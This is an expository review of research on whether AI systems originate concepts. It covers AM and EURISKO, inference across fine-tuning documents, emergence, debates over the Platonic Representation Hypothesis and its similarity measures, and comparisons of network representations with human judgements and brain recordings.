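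In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) explained how AM arrived at numbers. Lenat had given AM a test for whether two lists were equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether they were the same size. AM then used one of its heuristics to find a way to convert lists so that any two of the same size became equal. The conversion replaced every item with the symbol T, so (cat, dog, cow) and (red, blue, green) both became (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers". AM obtained arithmetic by restricting its list operations to them. For example, joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives five Ts, just as 2 + 3 = 5.

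Haase argued that AM had only produced a token for each size of list, and that Lenat himself had connected the tokens with the idea of number. The heuristic could recognise only a handful of simple changes to lists, so it could do nothing further with what it had produced, and AM used the heuristic only once. But AM's other heuristics used the tokens to produce the concept of a prime number and then Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. AM therefore had a reusable concept of number, though a thin one.

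In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) later attributed much of AM's success to Lisp. He explained that AM worked by making small changes to pieces of Lisp code. Because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related, changing the code for one useful mathematical concept often produced another. When he applied the same method to heuristics, the new ones were almost always useless. His next program, EURISKO, could make progress only after he designed a new language in which small changes to a heuristic usually made sense. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown said this raised the question of "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that programs discover.

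AM may still have discovered something, since number was not one of its starting concepts. But a program's run of discoveries may owe as much to a well-chosen language as to the program's ability to form concepts. The same doubt applies to DreamCoder, though less strongly. Its method worked in eight quite different domains, but the researchers gave it suitable basic commands in each, such as control of a pen for drawing.

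### Inference across training documents

Language models can sometimes work out something that no single training document states, even though they do not keep an explicit library. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this by further training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on facts that each gave partial evidence about something left unstated. In one task, the documents gave distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", such as 16,900 km to Sydney. Together, the distances implied that City 50337 was Paris.

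The researchers hid five cities in this way and trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on about 25,000 distances. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added small errors so that the model could not just match memorised distances. They then asked about the hidden cities without showing the distances again or letting the model write out its reasoning. The model named the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked what people eat there, it gave the right food a 57% probability even when the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries.

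Other tasks used mathematical functions and coins. After seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could often write down a simple function, including unusual ones such as x + 883, and could work backwards from an output to the input. It had trouble with more complicated functions and was only slightly better than the baseline at applying one function after another. In the coin task, the models had to tell whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to determine with 90% confidence. Their direct answers were often wrong, but the researchers could use the probabilities the models gave each answer to identify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

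In these tasks, a name such as "City 50337" indicated that there was something to identify. Treutlein and colleagues removed this clue in another task, where the outputs came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, such as x − 1 and 3x. GPT-3.5 learned to produce suitable outputs almost perfectly. It was poor at picking out the two functions from a list of five, but did better than the baseline.

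The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples directly into GPT-3.5's prompt. This essentially failed on the city and coin tasks, which suggests that the trained models had inferred the hidden facts during training rather than working them out when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Both models are now several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

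Benson-Tilsen objects that the models in this experiment had only attached new labels to things they could already represent. This is right about Paris but less clearly right about x + 883, since the model probably had no ready-made concept of that function. Fodor could still say that the model combined the concepts of addition and 883. The researchers chose all the hidden facts themselves, so none of the answers could be new to people. But the model did find a pattern that no single example revealed and use it to answer new kinds of questions, which is part of what originating a concept requires. The result would be more impressive if the model's earlier training had given it no words for the hidden pattern.

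### Compression during training

A network may also form concepts while learning to make predictions, without anyone hiding a pattern for it to find. Researchers often call an ability "emergent" if it appears suddenly as models get larger. In one set of three-digit addition tests, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Other researchers found that some such jumps became gradual improvements when they used a less all-or-nothing measure.

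In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that "emergence" should be reserved for cases where a network succeeds at a task using a new coarse-grained representation that it has formed internally, and that sudden improvement is the wrong criterion. Such a representation is an abstraction because it keeps only a few variables that still predict what will happen.

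Proponents of this view cite the Othello transformer, which represents the board internally, as a possible example. Othello has an enormous number of possible games, but every sequence of moves leads to a position on a board of 64 squares, each empty, black or white. If two games reach the same position with the same player to move, the same next moves are legal in both. A network that tracks the position can therefore ignore the moves that led to it.

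The board was new to the network, because its training data never described one. But people already knew about the board, and it was implicit in the rules of Othello, which determined every legal move in the data. Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that this is a clear case of emergence, because if the network computes the board with many separate rules, it compresses the game less than it first seemed to. They think there is only weak evidence that the network used its internal board, which seems too harsh, since editing that board changed the network's moves.

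They find another case more persuasive. In unpublished work on an image network, Guth and Ménard observed that the overall statistical pattern of the network's weights changed at the point where its errors on new images peaked and began to fall. This suggests that the network had reorganised its features and that the new ones generalised better. But this change does not show what the new features represent, or whether people already have concepts for them.

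Claims of emergence are hardest to establish for language models. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the more information language already contains about the world, the less surprising a language model's abilities are. Physicists, for example, already use pressure to summarize the behavior of many molecules, and a model can learn that summary from their writing. To show that a language model had formed its own summary, researchers would have to find one inside it that its training text did not supply.

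## Whether independently trained networks converge

If the world favours certain concepts, as Wentworth thinks, networks trained separately on different data and for different tasks should end up with similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that this is happening, and proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either one recover the same world behind them. In 2026 several groups disputed the evidence, largely over how to measure similarity.

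### Two measures of similarity

Researchers compare two networks by looking at how each one represents the same set of items. They can't compare the networks unit by unit, because one layer may have 1,000 units and the other 4,000, with no obvious match between them. Representational similarity is how closely the relative distances between items in one network match those in the other. To compare an image-only network with a text-only one, researchers use captioned photographs, giving the picture to one and the caption to the other.

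Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. For n items,

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the set of k items closest to item i in model A. Suppose there are five captioned photographs and k is 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model in this example places the items along a line.

| Item | Position in vision model | Its two nearest | Position in language model | Its two nearest | Share in common |
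|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | dog, cat | 0 | dog, cat | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | wolf, cat | 4 | cat, sofa | 0.5 |
| Cat | 3 | dog, wolf | 5 | dog, sofa | 0.5 |
| Sofa | 7 | car, cat | 7 | cat, dog | 0.5 |
| Car | 9 | sofa, cat | 12 | sofa, cat | 1 |

The vision model puts the dog beside the wolf, which it resembles. The language model puts the dog nearer the cat and the sofa, perhaps because people often write about all three together. The overlap is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.7, but even randomly chosen neighbours would give an average of k/(n − 1) = 0.5, because each item has only four possible neighbours.

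Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of items. For each model, researchers first subtract the average activations from those of each item. They then build a similarity matrix K̄, in which each entry is the inner product of two items' activations (multiply matching numbers and add the results). CKA is a normalised product of the two matrices:

CKA = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the overall size of each matrix, so CKA is 1 when the matrices are proportional. In the five-item example, CKA is 0.88. When the items are positions on a line, as they are here, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions.

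Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest, while CKA also depends on how far apart a model places unrelated items, such as a wolf and a car. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and saw only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They then chose neighbour overlap, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but they made this choice after seeing the weak result from CKA, the stricter measure.

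### How similarity rose with capability

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training task. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model's representation could support. They also measured how similar two models' representations were by checking how many of the 10 nearest neighbours of each photograph the models shared, using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that could handle more of the tasks had more similar representations.

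They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models that matched a strong vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

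The scores in this comparison only reached 0.16, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and the maximum is 1. On average, even the best-matched models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues offered three explanations for convergence. Every new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to do many tasks. Larger networks can compute a wider range of functions, which makes them more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. Finally, a very large network could fit its data in a needlessly complicated way, but training tends to favour simple solutions.

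They also worked out what networks might converge to in an idealised world. This world consists of separate events, and every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under their assumptions, the ideal network gives any two observations a and b the similarity

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

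The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. If snow and sledges occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the fraction is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.4. Since each event has one picture and one description, any two pictures occur together with the same probability as their descriptions. A network trained only on pictures would therefore learn the same similarities as one trained only on descriptions.

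A small test on real data used two separate arrangements of colours, one based on how often colours occurred together in photographs and the other on how language models represented the colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours as similar or different.

Real pictures and captions do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues asked whether language can describe the experience of a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggested that two models can agree only as far as their inputs share information. As support, they found that language models agreed more with vision models when the captions were more detailed. They also limited the hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks, because a system with one narrow task may do better by using shortcuts.

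Other researchers have objected that the supposed endpoint is unclear. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share some structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is. Huh and colleagues presented the formula above as only one candidate.

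### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that larger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more similar. Wider models have more units per layer, and when a layer has many units compared with the number of test items, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated representations. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and the best score tends to rise with the number of pairs, even if all the scores are due to chance.

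To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one, repeated the whole comparison, and again kept the best score over all layers. They did this many times and used roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a raw score of 0.3 becomes 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125.

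They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the 1,024 Wikipedia items from the original study. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on the size of the model. Further tests showed that models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart the items were.

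Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbour. But shared neighbourhoods would still fall far short of a shared model of reality.

### Larger test sets

A neighbourhood of ten items is not very local in a set of only 1,024. If only one other photograph shows a car, two models may both pick it as the nearest neighbour of a car photograph because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested larger sets in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With more items to choose from, the models might make different but sensible choices. The vision model might pick a different car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car in another pose.

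With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 when the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the measure still worked. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the researchers kept k at 1% of the items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues concluded that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues was really agreement on broad categories.

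The link between capability and similarity also weakened. On a million items with k = 10, stronger language models no longer matched the vision model better than weaker ones did, though the trend returned when k was 1% of the set. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, similarity levelled off among the newer models. The trend partly continued on two of the original measures, which test common sense and text prediction.

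Missing detail in the captions could explain some of the gap, so the researchers wrote much longer captions for a set of labelled photographs. Agreement rose but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. CKA then reached 83% to 92% of its level between two vision models, while a measure that ranks all the distances reached only 51% to 58%. The models shared the main divisions between the photographs but differed in how they arranged the details.

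### Relations and distances

The contrast between local and global agreement may also be misleading because neighbour overlap and CKA differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap compares which items each model places close together, while CKA also compares the numerical similarities between items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate this difference from the difference in scale.

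They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, as a global measure that ignores distances. In the five-item example, both models have the same tree, which links the wolf to the dog, the dog to the cat, the cat to the sofa and the sofa to the car. The tree overlap is therefore 1, although the neighbour overlap is 0.7. Across the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally rose with capability and closely tracked neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

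The researchers then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the two models agreed on its length:

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the lengths after rescaling, and τ controls how much a difference between them reduces the link's weight. This τ is not the threshold used in calibration. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.01, only 5.8% of the models' neighbour agreement and 5.5% of their tree agreement remained.

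Some of this drop is inevitable, because even a 1% difference in length removes most of a link's weight at τ = 0.01. The trend with capability also weakened as the requirement got stricter, which is more informative. You et al. concluded that models converge on relations between items at both local and global scales, but much less on distances.

### Criteria of different strength

Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that these studies reached different conclusions partly because they tested different things. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it must also meet the other. Agreement on all distances is a very strong criterion, and it implies agreement on neighbours and on trees. Two models can agree on neighbours but not on trees, or the reverse, as the five-item example shows. Models agree on all distances in the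 idealised world of Huh and colleagues, but the main evidence Huh and colleagues gave was neighbour overlap, a much weaker criterion.

Shi and colleagues attributed the fall in overlap on larger test sets at least partly to a change of scale. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 15 million items than among 1,024, so the larger test measures agreement about finer differences. In their own tests, the median overlap between vision and language models also fell, from 0.091 on 256 photographs to 0.0085 on 16,384. For language models that differed only in their random starting weights, the overlap hardly changed. The change of scale explains the fall, but it doesn't mean the models agree, because models with the same representation would agree at every scale.

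Shi and colleagues also questioned how much the trees add. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision model above, three of the four links do this, and only the link from cat to sofa joins separate groups. In a test with 2,047 items, about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared were nearest-neighbour links. Nearest-neighbour links make up about 85% of each tree, so a high share was expected. The remaining links overlapped more than chance in most pairs of models, but the team could not establish that this overlap grew with model size. The trees therefore offer some evidence that models share global structure, but little evidence that they converge towards it as they grow.

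Their most important objection was to the calibration. For randomly paired items, the average value of CKA is

√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

where D is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. With 1,024 items, two layers of effective dimension 50 would score about 0.05 by chance, and two of dimension 400 about 0.39. When researchers keep the best score over all layers, the threshold follows the layers with the highest chance scores, even if the models match best at other layers. The threshold can then rise faster than the real score as models grow.

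Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. In the table below, 1 means CKA with the vision models rose at every step up in size, and −1 means it fell at every step.

| Family of language models | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where raw CKA rose faster than the threshold. When the researchers compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question because calibration could have hidden it.

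This isn't evidence that global convergence is happening. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families each had only three sizes, which can be ranked in six ways, so even a perfect upward trend has a one-in-six chance of arising at random. The trends also depended on how the researchers prepared the activations. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme activations before rescaling them. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, both trends reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

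### Whether training forces networks to agree

Even networks trained on the same data and task may not have a single best representation to converge on. Suppose a network computes its output as W·h, where h is its representation and W is its last set of weights. For any invertible matrix V, the network could instead use V·h as its representation and W·V⁻¹ as its last weights. The output would be the same because V⁻¹ cancels V, but V may stretch the distances between items in the representation.

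Shi and colleagues tested this with very simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. With plain training, none of 48 pairs met the researchers' standard for agreement on distances, CKA or neighbours, regardless of how many examples the networks were trained on. When the researchers added a widely used penalty on large weights, pairs trained on at least 4,096 examples agreed reliably.

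The researchers expected that image networks trained without the penalty would not reliably share neighbours, but with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs did. Larger networks may therefore be more alike than the simple theory suggests, at least in their neighbours.

### Translating between models

Another way to compare two networks is to see whether one can use the other's representation. In a method called model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained layer. If the combined network works well, the two representations are compatible. Huh and colleagues cited a study in which researchers connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the combined model could answer questions about pictures and write captions. But the researchers trained that layer to connect the two models,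 so it may have learned some of the correspondence between their representations itself.

A stricter test is to translate between models without any matched examples. If two models arrange their embeddings (their representations of inputs) in nearly the same shape, it should be possible to line the shapes up without knowing which points correspond, as one could with two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. Jha and colleagues (2025) developed a method based on cycle consistency, in which a translator converts an embedding from model A's space to model B's and back, and is trained to return close to where it started. The translated embeddings also have to fit the arrangement in the other space, because otherwise a translator could turn "dog" into "cat" and then turn it back.

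Successful translation would be better evidence of shared structure than a score of 0.16, because it would show that the structure is rich enough to use. But Koepke and colleagues argue that results of this kind come from restricted settings and do not carry over to large, realistic collections of images and text. Their example is a different study, which matched images with words using two sets of 100 categories each, so it doesn't directly test Jha and colleagues' method. They also cite work in which networks were compatible in use even though their representations did not match. Translation is also weaker evidence when both models learned from web pages, because they have much more in common to begin with than a model trained on text and one trained on unlabelled video.

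### What agreement would show

Models could agree because they learned from the same people. Language models train on overlapping collections of human writing, and vision models train on photographs that people chose to take and share. Many of those people photographed and wrote about the same things, and grouped them in the same ways. Koepke and colleagues regard agreement on broad categories as "expected from overlapping internet data". Agreement between such models therefore does not establish that the world determines the concepts.

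In the original study, vision models trained on pictures paired with text matched language models better than other vision models did, which is a sign of this influence. The match got worse after further training on image classification. The colour test is harder to explain this way, because the colours that appear together in photographs depend partly on grass, sky and skin rather than on anyone's vocabulary, though people still chose what to photograph. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, and that most systems have to suit the same kinds of computer chip, either of which could make networks more alike.

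Most of the dispute also concerns the same small body of evidence. Huh, Gröger, You, Shi and their colleagues all used 1,024 items from Wikipedia and several of the same older families of language models. A better test would be to train some networks on overlapping data and others on data from unrelated sources, then check whether the second group still converged.

Even then, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, similarity scores cannot determine what an internal state stands for. Two dog classifiers, for instance, could agree perfectly because both respond to a mixture of fur and lawn. Landau and Keren recommend studying how later parts of the network use a representation and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. They do not dispute that models share useful structure, but they deny that this shows the models are recovering the structure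 of reality.

Disagreement between networks is also limited evidence that their concepts differ. A vision model that arranges cars by pose and a language model that arranges them by make could both have the concept "car". Low overlap among nearest neighbours doesn't refute Wentworth, because his natural latents may correspond to broad groupings rather than to every detail of the arrangement.

Networks that agree with each other may not agree with people. Adversarial examples that fool several networks in the same way suggest that networks can converge on patterns people do not use.

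## Whether networks group things as people do

Psychologists often study how people group things by showing them three objects and asking which one does not belong. The same test works on networks, and a network that chose at random would agree with a person one time in three. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, where people and vision models both reliably choose the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

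*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses a network's activations to determine its choice in this test, so the network does not have to answer questions. Researchers find the two pictures with the most similar representations, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

### From choices to a map

A single choice gives little information, so researchers collect many. Someone who picks the cake as the odd one out shows only that they find the tapir and the sheep more similar to each other than either is to the cake. The largest collection uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects. About 12,000 people made 4.7 million choices about these objects online. That is less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets, but each object appears in thousands of the choices.

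An algorithm then turns the choices into a map. It scores each object on a set of dimensions, predicts people's choices from the scores, and adjusts the scores until the predictions are as accurate as possible. Scores cannot be negative and most are close to zero, so a few dimensions are enough to describe each object. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses such a map with 66 dimensions, including "red", "round" and "animal-related".

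| Object | Food | Red | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cake | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching scores. It is 2 for the apple and the cake, 1 for the apple and the fire engine, and 0 for the cake and the fire engine, so the fire engine is the likely odd one out. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, give a formula for how likely. For objects a, b and c, the probability that someone chooses a is

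exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

where S_bc is the similarity of b and c, and T controls how much the choices vary. With T = 1, the formula predicts that 67% of people choose the fire engine, 24% the cake and 9% the apple.

When 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, each person's choice matched the majority of the others only 67.8% of the time. No model can predict individual choices much better than this, so a model that predicts half of them correctly is about halfway between guessing and the practical maximum.

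### Relations between categories

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, looked for the kinds of triplet on which vision models and people disagree. They collected new choices from 473 people, using three kinds of triplet. In some, the pictures came from three different categories, such as a lizard, a fern and a lorry. In others, all three came from one category, such as three dogs, or two came from one category and the third from another.

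| Pictures in the triplet | Agreement among people | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| All one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured agreement among people by comparing each person's choice with the majority choice of the others. They also scored the models against the majority. A model can therefore score higher than people do by matching the majority more often than any one person does.

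The original models did best when two of the pictures shared a category, and image classifiers got the top scores there. When all three categories differed, one classifier scored only 36.1%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. This fits how classifiers learn, since training rewards them for distinguishing lizards from ferns but does little to make them place lizards closer to dogs than to ferns. Before retraining, the classifier that scored 36.1% placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

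The problem extended beyond classifiers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two since-superseded Google models that handle both text and images, did only about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then retrained the vision models to group things more like people. The THINGS choices cover too few pictures to train a large network on directly, because it would fit those pictures too closely and lose other abilities. So they froze one strong vision model and trained a small linear layer on top of it to predict the THINGS choices. This "teacher" reached 61.7% accuracy on choices held back from training, out of a maximum of about 66.7%. They used it to generate millions of human-like choices about a much larger set of photographs, and trained the other models on those.

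The retrained models matched people much better, especially on triplets from three different categories. On those triplets, the models also tended to be less certain when people took longer to choose. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Retraining also made the models better at classifying new pictures from one labelled example of each class, with improvements in 32 of 40 comparisons. This fits Wentworth's idea that human concepts are useful summaries, but people also chose the test categories. The experiment shows that a vision model can learn the human arrangement, but the original models had not formed it on their own.

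### Visual and conceptual dimensions

An accuracy score measures how often a network and a person agree, but not which properties each relies on. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the properties directly. They treated VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, as a participant, deriving 20 million odd-one-out choices from its activations for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then built one map from these choices and another from people's choices.

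The maps were about the same size, with 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, such as "food", "technology", "round" and "green". But two experts who rated every dimension found that people's were mostly about what an object is or is for, while far more of the network's were about how it looks, or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. An analysis that did not depend on the experts' judgement gave a similar result.

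The researchers also tested whether the network's dimensions matched the labels people had given them. They used an image generator to make pictures that scored as high as possible on a given dimension, and the pictures fitted its label. But a direct comparison with people's dimensions showed that the network's only approximated the human ones and did not track a single property as consistently as their labels suggested.

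The same choice can therefore have different causes. A person and a network may both reject the starfish, the person because it is not a mammal and the network because it has no fur. Their choices would differ on a hairless cat, but a test without such cases would not reveal the difference.

The dimensions that networks share are also closer to people's. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* split the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and measured how often each dimension reappeared in other models. The half that reappeared most often predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half. The common dimensions were also easier for people to interpret and had more to do with differences between categories. This is some evidence against the worry that networks converge mainly on patterns foreign to people, but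 42% is much closer to chance than to the rate at which people agree with one another.

### What brings networks closer to people

Muttenthaler's team found in 2022 that a vision model's training data and task strongly predicted how well it matched people, while its size and design mattered little. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues asked the same question about 77 language models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025). They chose 128 of the THINGS objects and asked each model 35,000 questions, such as whether a lion was more similar to a banjo or a car. Mapping n objects in d dimensions takes roughly n × d × log₂ n such answers, or about 26,900 for 128 objects in 30 dimensions (128 × 30 × 7).

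The researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then calculated how much of the variation in the human map it explained. Larger models and models trained on more text generally matched people better. But when the researchers considered all the factors together, neither total size nor the amount of text had a significant effect of its own. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, further training to follow instructions, and wider layers also helped. Training on images as well as text did not help, but the study included few models of that kind.

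The effect of instruction tuning is hard to interpret. Studdiford and colleagues built the maps from the models' answers, so tuning could make a map more human-like by making the model better at answering the questions, without changing how it represents lions. The study is also correlational. To isolate a cause, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect.

Two other results suggest that a model can match people well without being highly capable. Some open models with much lower scores on standard tests matched people better than GPT-5.4. FastText, an older and much smaller program that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, also did notably well. Simple patterns in how people use words may therefore be enough to recover much of how people group everyday objects.

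Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, tried to improve the match without using data on people's choices. They suspected that human representations are flexible because people constantly have to learn new groupings from a few examples. To imitate this, they trained a network on thousands of short tasks, each with a hidden rule, such as whether a picture shows a small animal. The network had to work out the rule from feedback given after each picture.

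This training adjusted the representations from four existing vision models, and all four then predicted people's THINGS choices better. A network that learned the same rules without having to work out which one applied matched people less well in most comparisons. Rules about textures and parts of objects also helped less than rules about abstract categories. These results give better evidence about why a network might come to group things as people do than retraining on human choices does. But human categories may still have had an influence, because the researchers took the rules from features inside CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text.

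People's groupings change with context, so even a map that matched them on average would not capture those changes. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) used choices that people made while looking at an additional picture. One triplet showed a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model that ignored the context paired the canoe with the cart, as vehicles, and chose the dog as the odd one out. People who also saw a deer chose the canoe, because the other two pictures contained animals.

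Born and colleagues added a component that uses the context picture to change how much each direction in the representation counts towards similarity. With the deer as context, it increased the similarity between pictures of animals and reduced it between pictures of vehicles. The component improved accuracy by up to 15%. It also helped models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already retrained, so a single fixed arrangement does not capture everything people do when they judge similarity.

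### Comparisons with brains

Brain recordings let researchers compare people and models without relying on people's choices. Researchers usually show the same pictures or text to a person and a model, then fit a linear map that predicts the brain's response from the model's activations. They test the map on items they did not use to fit it.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared models, mostly language models, with functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow. Larger models generally predicted brain activity better. But when one team compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. A larger model gives the linear map more numbers, so its predictions may improve even if its concepts are no more human. Results for instruction tuning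 also conflicted. One study found an average improvement of 6%, while another found no significant benefit among models of similar size. López-Cardona and colleagues still concluded that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, which seems generous given these conflicts.

Some of the agreement between networks and people seems to go beyond the form of the input. According to research cited in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, a language model's representation of a caption matches brain responses in people looking at the picture the caption describes. Demircan and colleagues found that their learning tasks improved predictions of activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes, though they had scans from only three people.

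Most of these studies predict the brain from the model. If the two shared the same representation, prediction should also work in the other direction. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tested both directions with recordings from 168 sites in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys viewing 3,200 pictures. The monkeys' neurons explained only 12% of the variation in the units of an ordinary vision model. Prediction from model to brain worked much better, as in an earlier study.

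This could mean that the model contains a lot that the brain does not, including concepts foreign to monkeys and people. But 168 sites are a tiny sample of the visual cortex, so the missing information may be in neurons that nobody recorded.

When Kostousov and colleagues trained the model to concentrate its activity in fewer directions, the neurons explained 29% of the variation in the model's activity instead of 12%. The harmonic mean of the scores for predicting the model from the brain and the brain from the model rose from about 20% to 31%. If those figures are accurate, prediction from model to brain fell from roughly 60% to 33%. They described this loss as modest, but it is large, and it partly explains why the two scores became more equal.

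### When the best fit is the wrong model

Fitting a linear map can change how a network appears to group things. In the toy layer described earlier, a photograph of a dog in bright light is at (5, 3), one of a cat in bright light is at (3, 5) and one of a dog in dim light is at (2, 1). The two bright photographs are closest together, so the dim dog is the odd one out. A linear map that subtracts the second unit's value from the first gives the photographs scores of 2, −2 and 1, so the two dogs are now closest and the cat is the odd one out.

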